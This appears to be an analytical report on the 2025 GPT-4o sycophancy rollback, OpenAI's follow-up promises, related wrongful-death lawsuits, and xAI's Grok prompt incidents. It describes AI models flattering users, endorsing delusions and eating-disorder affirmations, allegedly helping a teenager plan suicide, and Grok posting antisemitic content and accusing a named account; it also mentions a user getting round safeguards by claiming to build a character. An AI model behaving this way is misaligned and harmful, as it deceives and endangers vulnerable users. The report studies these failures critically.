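OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", even though the evaluations and A/B results were positive. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users who had tried the model, and it now calls that decision "the wrong call".

Lambert is sympathetic, since he estimates that a lab looks at hundreds of signals before a release and thinks researchers are trained to improve measurable scores and distrust gut feelings. Models that seem slightly strange are also common, and it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. An executive who sees good scores and one vague objection will usually go with the scores.

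Under the release rules, problems of personality and tone did not formally block a launch, so the testers had to persuade somebody to stop a release that would otherwise go ahead. They also had no score to support their concerns, because the company had not built a test for the behavior that bothered them.

Commercial pressure may be another reason. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and that by that month the rate at which people returned to the chatbot daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Lambert, by contrast, reports that for the people who train model behaviour at the leading labs, increasing user retention "isn't remotely on their radar", and he rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made its model flattering on purpose. Both accounts could be true. Even if the trainers never thought about retention, the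 product managers could have chosen the version that people came back to, and so released a flattering model without intending to.

The update also came out quickly. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported a post in which Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, said the company had never shipped an update to the main GPT-4o line faster. Georgetown Law cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. Haste may have mattered, but extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to find out what the testers had noticed, because more time on the same tests would have produced the same good scores.

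OpenAI did not say who had final authority to approve the update. In July 2025, Georgetown Law still listed the approval process, and who was accountable for it, among its open questions.

### From rollout to rollback

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Altman announced on X that the company had improved the model's "intelligence and personality", and McLaughlin called the model "super engaging". OpenAI's release notes described "subtle changes" meant to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. The word "sycophancy" first appeared in the notes on 29 April, in the entry that announced the reversal.

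Users complained almost at once, and many posted screenshots. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. Willison (2025) cited a Reddit post in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" genius and, according to the post's title, recommended putting $30,000 into it. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) describes a user who asked about their IQ in a message deliberately filled with spelling and grammar mistakes. ChatGPT estimated a score of 130 to 145. Another user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley at the cost of three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT replied that he had prioritised what mattered most to him.

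Other examples were more serious. An X account that often criticises AI companies posted a prompt in which a user had stopped taking medication and left their family, convinced that the family was behind radio signals coming through the walls. GPT-4o replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and GPT-4o wrote them. Another user posted screenshots that he said showed GPT-4o openly endorsing terrorism.

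Many of these prompts were staged, so they show what the model would write but not how often people in trouble received such answers. Some complaints, however, came from ordinary use. One Reddit user wrote that a friend with relationship problems had found ChatGPT helpful in the past, but that it now confirmed the friend's every negative thought and told the friend to break up.

OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It therefore noticed the problem quickly, about two days after the rollout ended and three after it began. OpenAI did not say which signal revealed the problem. Complaints seem more likely than click rates, because the click rates had looked good before the launch.

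Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the two versions. The old one told the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday McLaughlin wrote that OpenAI had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had now found an "antidote". But OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction was not the cause and that the new prompt was a stopgap while it replaced the model. The stopgap also seems not to have fully fixed the problem, because the account on X posted the medication example on Monday, although the conversation may have taken place earlier.

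The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took around 24 hours, ending on Tuesday. Users had the new model with its original prompt for up to three and a half days, and some version of it for up to five. A small group had used it earlier in the A/B test, but OpenAI did not publish the test's dates. The fault may be older than the update. On Sunday 27 April, Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates, and eWeek's *ChatGPT’s Flattery Problem* connects complaints about an over-eager ChatGPT with the update of 27 March.

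OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and most users had the update for about four days, from Friday to Tuesday. As a rough estimate, if each person used ChatGPT on only one day a week, and those days were spread evenly, four-sevenths of them, or about 286 million people, would have been exposed to the update. If everyone used it daily, all 500 million would have been exposed.

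This figure includes people who were not harmed. Some had chosen another of OpenAI's models, and many only wanted help with code or a recipe, for which a little flattery is merely irritating. The new prompt reduced the effect after Sunday night, and most people who hear that their idea is brilliant do not act on it. To estimate the harm, one would need to know how often the flattery changed what somebody did, and OpenAI has released nothing that would help estimate this. If, hypothetically, it happened to one user in a million, the number would be in the hundreds; at one in ten thousand, it would be in the tens of thousands.

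### Approved in aggregate, exposed by screenshots

Bing Chat's menacing answers had been too rare to lower Microsoft's approval rate. OpenAI's problem was worse because GPT-4o's faulty answers raised the company's figures. A user who was told that their business plan was genius had good reason to return the next day and none to click thumbs-down. Collecting more of this data would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

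The screenshots made the sycophancy easy to see because their readers were not the ones being praised. People can mistake a chatbot's compliment for good judgement in their own conversations, but it is much harder to believe once they have seen the same chatbot call a stranger's plan to sell excrement brilliant. Many of the people posting had also chosen ideas so bad that the right answer was obvious. Over a weekend, they in effect ran the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked. By the time of the rollback, developer Tim Duffy had already built a public benchmark for sycophancy, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025).

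Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for 72 hours during its leadership crisis in November 2023, argued that the whole industry would run into this problem. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, he called it the inevitable result of shaping a model's personality with A/B tests. Such tests do reward whatever users like, but "inevitable" is too strong, because a company can also test for sycophancy and block the launch of a model that fails, even if users prefer it.

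The clumsiness of the flattery also mattered. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o was so bad at it. A model that praised only plausible ideas, and in moderate terms, would have done just as well in the A/B test, but few people would have posted screenshots of it.

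### Was the fault too subtle to find before release?

OpenAI's defence is that evaluations "won't catch everything". It says it tests extensively for known dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, before a launch, but that real use helps it find subtle or emerging problems, such as changes in tone. This is the company's own favourable reading of a rollback, and it has some merit.

Thegradual rollout of the GPT-4o update doesn't fit well with the argument that real use exposes faults that testing misses. Expert testers sensed the fault before release, in the hands-on conversations that OpenAI uses to catch what automated tests and A/B tests miss. The A/B test gave the model to a small number of real users, much as iterative deployment recommends, but the results were favorable and didn't reveal the fault. The full release exposed it because people compared their conversations in public, which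 OpenAI hadn't arranged.

OpenAI could better defend the release by arguing that testers often raise false alarms. If testers feel that something is slightly off before most launches, and most of those launches turn out fine, overruling them was a reasonable policy that failed once. Outsiders cannot judge this because OpenAI has not published how often its testers object. Even so, a vague objection can justify further checks when it doesn't justify cancelling a launch. The update had no public deadline, and asking the model to assess some plainly bad ideas would have taken an afternoon.

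### What OpenAI promised

On 29 April OpenAI said that it would refine its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, add guardrails for honesty and transparency, and let more users test models before release. It also promised a choice of default personalities and said it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour. The commitments of 2 May deal more directly with the release process:

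- OpenAI will treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as launch-blocking, and will stop a launch on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B results look good.
- It will make sycophancy evaluations part of the deployment process.
- In some cases it will add an "alpha" phase, in which users who have opted in try a model before launch and give direct feedback.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing will count for more in the final decision.
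- It will improve its offline evaluations and A/B experiments, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It will announce updates to ChatGPT's models, however subtle, and explain their known limitations.

The first two measures could have stopped this update by themselves if they had been in force in April. The first covers nearly the same situation OpenAI had just faced, but calls for the opposite decision. It depends on judgement, since somebody has to decide when a tester's unease is serious enough to count. It is easier to hold a company to a sycophancy evaluation, because the evaluation produces a score. An alpha phase would help only if its volunteers wrote down what bothered them. If they only gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, OpenAI would learn little more than it does from an A/B test.

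In its post of 29 April, OpenAI said it was revising its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Of its promises, this comes closest to addressing the cause, but much depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people who tried HH came back to it more often than to rival versions, so a measure that relied on return visits would also have favoured HH.

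## What the GPT-4o rollback did and did not fix

### The version OpenAI restored

On 29 April 2025 OpenAI told users that ChatGPT was running an earlier version of GPT-4o "with more balanced behavior". This version, which dated from late March and which staff called GG, probably was more balanced than the withdrawn update. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was also sycophantic, and it was among the updates Altman had complained about on X on 27 April. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes the same post, in which he promised fixes, "some today and some this week".

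OpenAI could have rolled back further, but it chose GG to keep the March update's improvements in maths, science and coding. GG's month of service counted in its favour as a fallback. But OpenAI's release process did not yet include an evaluation for sycophancy, the fault that prompted the rollback, so OpenAI had little basis for judging how GG compared with earlier versions.

Signs of trouble also appeared before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but was not yet checking conversations for signs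 of psychological distress.

OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the model it kept in service. But the company concedes in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with its next major model, that such changes have "a more limited impact" than post-training.

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler asked whether the rollback had worked and what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one in April. The system card gives a partial answer. On a fixed set of messages chosen because they might draw out a bad response, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy in August 2025, and its replacement scored 0.052 (lower is better). By OpenAI's own measure, GPT-4o was still nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement. The card gives no score for the withdrawn update, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the rollback removed, or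 whether the new test would have distinguished the withdrawn version from GG.

In an informal check just after the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, and it answered that there was no evidence that any human is a literal deity (CNN, 2025). One blunt question is a weak test because the worse cases tended to build up gradually. Georgetown Law quotes a user who said that after an hour of conversation, GPT-4o began insisting the user was a divine messenger.

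The best outside evidence on long conversations comes from an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and early July 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. A version of Claude played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, starting from 250 scenarios. Claude Opus 4 then graded the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. The tests covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and two Claude models.

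All six models showed some sycophancy, and only o3 did well enough that the Anthropic team was not particularly worried about it. In some conversations, models went beyond praise and endorsed the decisions of simulated users who appeared delusional. The models usually pushed back at first and suggested seeking help, but became encouraging within a few turns if the user ignored the suggestion. This happened most often with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.

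The exercise is weaker evidence about ChatGPT than it may seem. Anthropic tested the models through the developer interface, without ChatGPT's instructions and filters, and the simulated situations were extreme. The team calls the absolute scores meaningless because they depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of scenarios. But Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate a fault that its own flagship model shares. And because the slide was gradual, a test made of single questions would miss much of the problem.

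### What improved with GPT-5

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default on 7 August 2025, a hundred days after the rollback ended. This time OpenAI changed the training itself. It had the model answer conversations resembling real use, scored each answer for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. Training in April had rewarded users' approval, which tends to favour flattery, so the new training also penalised flattery.

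OpenAI also reports that, in early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy in a random sample of answers was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. This is stronger evidence than the offline score because real users wrote the prompts. Still, OpenAI decided what counted as sycophancy and had trained the model against a score it created. Such training can make a model more honest, or it can teach the model to flatter in ways the grader doesn't recognise, and OpenAI's figures can't fully distinguish between the two.

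Outside testers also found improvement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and fitted its advice to the condition, while GPT-4o tended to offer a generic crisis line. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. A lab at MIT also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, though it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

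OpenAI kept working on this, consulting more than 170 mental health experts for an update in early October 2025. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI claims a 65–80% reduction in answers that fell short of what it wanted. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 10 October 2026, gives later results. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce apparent delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI says its newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

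These improvements are real, and together they are a better argument for learning from deployment than the rollback itself. They also took months.

### How OpenAI's promises fared

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and it evidently did so for GPT-5. For later models, this is harder to confirm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) contains no sycophancy score, and neither do the safety sections of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI may well have run the tests, since it promised to use them but did not promise to publish the results, but outsiders can't check.

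The two cards do describe simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, in which an artificial user reacts to each answer and the grader checks every response, not just the last. This design is well suited to detecting the slide that Bowman and colleagues observed. It doesn't replace a sycophancy score, though, because a model could avoid encouraging emotional reliance and still praise a terrible business plan.

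OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a launch is its most important and the hardest to check. It released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 even though the model did worse than its predecessor on offline tests of self-harm conversations. OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online trials and would investigate the disparity. Good results with real users had also outweighed a warning in April 2025, but this time OpenAI did better by checking the online answers for safety as well as popularity.

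OpenAI had listed hallucination as a concern that could block a release, but it later released an update that did worse than an earlier version on tests of factual accuracy and mental health. On 29 October 2026, it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August version. Its score on OpenAI's mental health benchmark fell from 51.7 to 48.7, with a standard error of about one point.

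Neither release proves that OpenAI broke its commitment, because it promised only to "formally consider" such problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It could have considered a regression and decided that it was small enough to accept. To check whether OpenAI applied the rule, an outsider would need to know the threshold or hear of a launch that OpenAI had blocked over flattery or a similar fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does describe alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. However, OpenAI introduced them as a precaution for a model with unusual hacking ability, so they are weak evidence of how it handles a flattering chatbot.

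OpenAI said only that it planned an opt-in **alpha testing** phase "in some cases". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real tasks before the model's release. That is testing by outsiders before launch, but it isn't obviously the same as letting ordinary users volunteer and say what bothers them. The promise is worded so loosely that it is hard to see what would break it.

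OpenAI has a better record on **fuller release notes**, at least in the Luna case. In April 2025 its notes referred to "subtle changes". In October 2026 OpenAI stated in the notes that the update was meant to reduce overly flattering language, and it disclosed the rise in errors the same day in an addendum to the system card. However, Infobae reports that the error rates appear only in a chart, without figures in the text. It also cites the website Mixed, which observed that the release note gives no example conversations or comparative results on flattery. The note therefore doesn't show whether the update reduced flattery.

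The shorter post of 29 April 2025 promised a choice of default personalities, which users now have. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set the goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

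Daily use is a doubtful measure of long-term satisfaction. OpenAI and MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month in the autumn of 2024. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes. OpenAI says it looks at whether users return because that shows they find ChatGPT useful.

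OpenAI has at least once kept its promise on sycophancy evaluations, has delivered the promised personalities, and has kept much of its promise on release notes. Outsiders can't verify its use of the blocking rule. OpenAI hasn't demonstrably broken any of its promises, partly because it worded them carefully.

### The lawsuits and their dates

The best-known lawsuit over ChatGPT and suicide does not concern the few days before OpenAI withdrew its dangerously flattering update. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) sets out their allegations. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided suicidal thoughts to it. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o fostered his dependence, urged him to hide his intentions from his family and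 helped him plan his death. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that no one intervened.

OpenAI responded in court that November. According to Orlins's summary in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, which is openly hostile to the company, OpenAI argued that Adam had violated its terms of use, he was under 18 and lacked parental consent, ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and he had got around its safeguards by saying he was "building a character". Outside court, OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

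Other families make related claims:

- Sam Nelson's parents allege that ChatGPT coached their 19-year-old son towards a fatal combination of drugs. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and told Reuters, in CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026), that he had used an earlier version that is no longer available.
- Alice Carrier's mother alleges that the chatbot validated her daughter's suicidal thoughts and criticised her partner, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026).
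- Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports.
- Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan to take their daughter, who had epilepsy, off her medication in 25 days. In IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, OpenAI replied that she had used a model it has since discontinued.
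- Mathias Habib's parents allege that ChatGPT led their 15-year-old son from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism and did not alert them when he asked about ending his life. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives their account.

The withdrawn update was in general service from 24 to 29 April 2025. Measured against those dates, the cases look like this:

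| Case | Model | Conversations at issue | Death | Relation to the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | GPT-4o | From late 2024 | 11 April 2025 | 13 days before it |
| Nelson | GPT-4o | From 2024 | May 2025 | Days or weeks after it |
| Carrier | GPT-4o | From January 2024 | 2 July 2025 | Nine weeks after it |
| Soelberg and Adams | GPT-4o | Weeks before the deaths | August 2025 | Three to four months after it |
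| Wan | GPT-4o | January and February 2026 | 12 February 2026 | Over nine months after it |
| Habib | Not specified | January to April 2026 | 22 April 2026 | Almost a year after it |

None of these deaths fell within the five days. Nelson and Carrier used ChatGPT both before and after them, so the update may have played some part in their conversations, but it can't account for allegations that begin months earlier. In Raine's case it can't have played any part, unless he was in the small group that tried it in the A/B test. GG, on the other hand, was the default for about the last two weeks of his life, and OpenAI made it the default again 18 days after he died. (The company can't have had the case in mind, since his parents sued only in August.)

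The plaintiffs also blame decisions OpenAI made before the April update. Complaints from November 2025 allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week before releasing GPT-4o in May 2024. The Raines blame a February 2025 change to OpenAI's rules for the model, after which, they say, their son's use rose from a few dozen chats a day to a few hundred. If the plaintiffs are right, the fault lay in GPT-4o itself, and the April update made it obvious.

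No court has yet decided whether they are right in any of these cases. The one ruling, from April 2026, only allowed a federal suit for Soelberg's estate to proceed alongside a state suit for his mother's estate. Causation is also hard to prove, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and some of them would have come to harm without it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died, but this count can't show how many of the crises the chatbot caused. The chat logs may still show what the model wrote to people in distress in each case.

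The number of suits keeps growing. A coordinated proceeding in California had at least 18 by June 2026, when Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. In October, the Wall Street Journal counted at least 13 suits alleging harm from GPT-4o specifically. That month, IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reported two new claims of psychosis induced by ChatGPT, and Arizona accused the company of hiding features that made the chatbot extraordinarily compliant.

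### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and the protests were so strong that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying subscribers. Telecinco's *OpenAI apaga ChatGPT 4-o, su modelo más polémico por ser 'complaciente'* (2026) relays accounts of people who cried and felt they had lost a friend.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, although developers could still access it for a time. By then only 0.1% of customers used it, according to OpenAI. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, which draws on TechCrunch, estimates that this was about 800,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that week, in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, that some of them still didn't want to give it up.

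There is a respectable case for OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o in August. Adults had come to rely on it, most of them without harm, and the company had removed it overnight. But OpenAI's own test, published that month, had rated GPT-4o nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement. The decision kept GPT-4o available for six more months, and Wan died one day before they ended. If her parents' allegations hold up, she followed the advice of a model that OpenAI had withdrawn and then brought back because users wanted it.

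OpenAI also made its newer models somewhat warmer again. In mid-October 2025 Altman wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and on 12 November it released the chattier GPT-5.1. Vice's *OpenAI Updated ChatGPT to a New, Chattier Attitude. Again* (2025) expressed unease about the model's friendliness but, on first impressions, found it casual without being sycophantic. A model can be warm and still disagree with people, but a company may not be able to tell from users' reactions whether its model is merely warm or also sycophantic.

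### Whether users notice flattery

Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study that *Science* published in March 2026. The researchers examined 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that when people described personal dilemmas, the models took their side 49% more often than humans did. (If human advisers sided with the person in 40 cases out of 100, the models would do so in about 60.) The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they had been right.

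If people like sycophantic answers and feel surer of themselves afterwards, those most affected by the fault are the least likely to report it. That would weaken the favourable reading of rollbacks, which counts user complaints as part of the safeguards. OpenAI's A/B test of April 2025 fits this pattern, and so do the complaints that August, when many of the loudest were about losing the more sycophantic model.

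The April 2025 protests are a weak counterexample because the protesters were mostly objecting to crude flattery in other people's screenshots, while the Stanford participants were getting advice on their own dilemmas.

By September 2026, ChatGPT users on Reddit disagreed about whether the flattery had faded or had only become harder to spot. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes five small tests of this. In one, the reporter told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and more connected, and it agreed only in part. When she claimed the opposite in a fresh conversation, the answer began "Broadly, yes." She took this as a slight shift towards her stated opinion, but a model that consistently rated social media as doing more harm than good would also give both answers.

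Her method is still sound, and a developer can repeat it over thousands of paired questions, including ones where the right answer is known, while an ordinary user sees the answer to only one question in each pair. OpenAI's latest Model Spec, from October 2026, drops most of the detailed rules on style and has the model adapt its tone to each person's preferences, which makes such tests more necessary. It also lists honesty among its five core values, and this will sometimes conflict with adapting to a user who prefers to hear that they are right.

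## Grok in 2025: the promises of May, the outputs of July and what followed

In May 2025, after a failure of its chatbot Grok, xAI made firmer promises than OpenAI's, and a worse failure tested them less than eight weeks later. Anyone on X, Musk's social network, can tag Grok's account in a post, and the bot replies publicly underneath, so other people can read its replies immediately without waiting for a screenshot.

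### February and May: two edits to the prompt

In early 2025 Grok's answers named Musk and Donald Trump among the leading sources of misinformation on X. In February someone at xAI edited the system prompt to make the bot disregard sources making that claim. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineering lead, blamed a rogue employee, and the company reversed the edit soon after users reported it, according to All Global News' *XAI on Grok's White Genocide Claims*. The company said the employee had come from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

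According to The Decoder, Grok's replies to the same questions stayed softer after xAI removed the instruction. In tests that April, they no longer repeated the criticism, though xAI said it had left the prompt alone. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also steering the bot by other means, such as further training. This is only a suspicion, because Grok also draws on searches, whose results change from day to day. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be open about such controls as well.

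At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone made what xAI called an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide* quotes the company's statement that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The topic was "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk has repeatedly amplified. Grok brought it up in replies on almost any subject. A user who asked about a picture of a dog got a long reply about killings of white farmers, as did people who asked about baseball and cartoons. When users objected, Grok apologized and then returned to South Africa in the same reply. Aric Toler of The New York Times was the first to document the pattern. X then appears to have deleted many of the replies.

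A day later Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. As of 19 May xAI had not said whether the two events had the same cause. The Decoder suggests they may have, because the altered prompt reportedly told the bot to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" in general. The evidence for that wording is weak because it comes from Grok's own output, and a model can output instructions it was never given. If the wording is accurate, someone wrote a general instruction with one subject in mind and the model applied it to another. By 21 May the bot was again answering both questions from mainstream academic sources.

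### What xAI promised

xAI explained itself on the evening of Thursday 15 May. It restored the earlier prompt, which makes this a rollback in the strict sense, and announced new safeguards. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* and All Global News list them:

- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, with a log of changes, so that the public could comment on every alteration.
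- Additional checks would ensure that no employee could change the prompt without a review. (xAI already had a review process, but whoever made the edit in May had got round it.)
- A team on duty around the clock would respond to incidents that automated systems missed.

These were reasonable measures against a rogue employee, and publishing the prompts went further than most companies had gone. But a reviewer can read and approve a new line without knowing how it will affect the model's output. Finding that out requires running the model on a set of test posts before release. xAI didn't promise to do this, even though the episode had just shown how widely one line could affect Grok's replies.

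### Five days in July

In June Musk said that xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and retrain on the result. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the newspaper's comparison of Grok's answers to the same questions under successive versions of its prompt. Musk, who was unhappy with Grok's politics, had accused it of "parroting legacy media" after one answer and promised a fix. By 6 July xAI had told Grok to be politically incorrect, and Grok's answer about political violence now linked the left with more violent incidents since 2016.

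The main events, in Pacific time, were these:

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| By Sunday 6 July | xAI adds a line on politically incorrect claims to the public prompt |
| Monday 7 July, about 11 PM | An update to the bot's code goes live |
| Tuesday 8 July, 7:53 AM | A news report describes users' complaints of a rightward tilt |
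| Tuesday 8 July, morning | xAI notices "undesired responses" |
| Tuesday 8 July, about 3:13 PM | xAI suspends the bot's replies |
| Tuesday 8 July, by 6:08 PM | A statement on Grok's account says that xAI is removing posts |
| Night of 11 to 12 July | xAI apologises and explains the cause |

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the new line in the public prompt instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On Tuesday morning, when the story was still about political slant, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described another instruction, to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

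Grok's outputs soon became much worse. In one widely viewed thread, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods. Daily Dot's *Grok went on racist rampage across X* reports that the account, in the name of Cindy Steinberg, was probably fake. The bot also posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", a character from the video game Wolfenstein. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that a later reply called the name "pure satire". X deleted many of the posts, and Turkey banned the chatbot that week for insulting the country's president.

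That same Tuesday, a statement on Grok's account said that xAI had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" since learning of the content. It added that the company could quickly identify problems and update the model "thanks to the millions of users on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

This statement, which xAI issued within hours of the failure, sums up the favourable reading of a quick correction. It is partly true, since many people on X did flag the replies. But in May xAI had said that its own team would watch for this kind of output, and now it was thanking the people who had received it. The sentence about banning hate speech also suggests that xAI had no working filter to check replies before the bot posted them, or had one too weak to stop praise of Hitler. Such a filter is an obvious safeguard for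 an account that publishes automatically to a large audience.

### xAI's explanation

The thread of 12 July opened with an apology for the bot's "horrific behavior". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes its claim that the root cause was an update, active for 16 hours, to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning the software that prepares the model's input. The update brought back deprecated code, which programmers had marked as outdated but not removed. xAI said this code made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

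When somebody tags Grok, the software assembles a text from the system prompt, the posts in the thread and the user's request, and the model continues that text. Willison (2025) reproduces the three instructions in the old code that xAI blamed. One described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last was to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat what the original post already contained.

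xAI ascribed several effects to these lines. The wish to be engaging could override the bot's core values and lead to unethical or controversial opinions. The lines also reinforced any leaning that users had already introduced, including hate speech in the same thread. And the instruction about tone made the bot give priority to matching earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused. A thread can feed on itself this way. A hateful post gets a hateful reply, which becomes part of the text that the model receives when the next user tags it. Bing Chat had picked up its users' tone without being told to, but in Grok's case somebody had written it down as an order.

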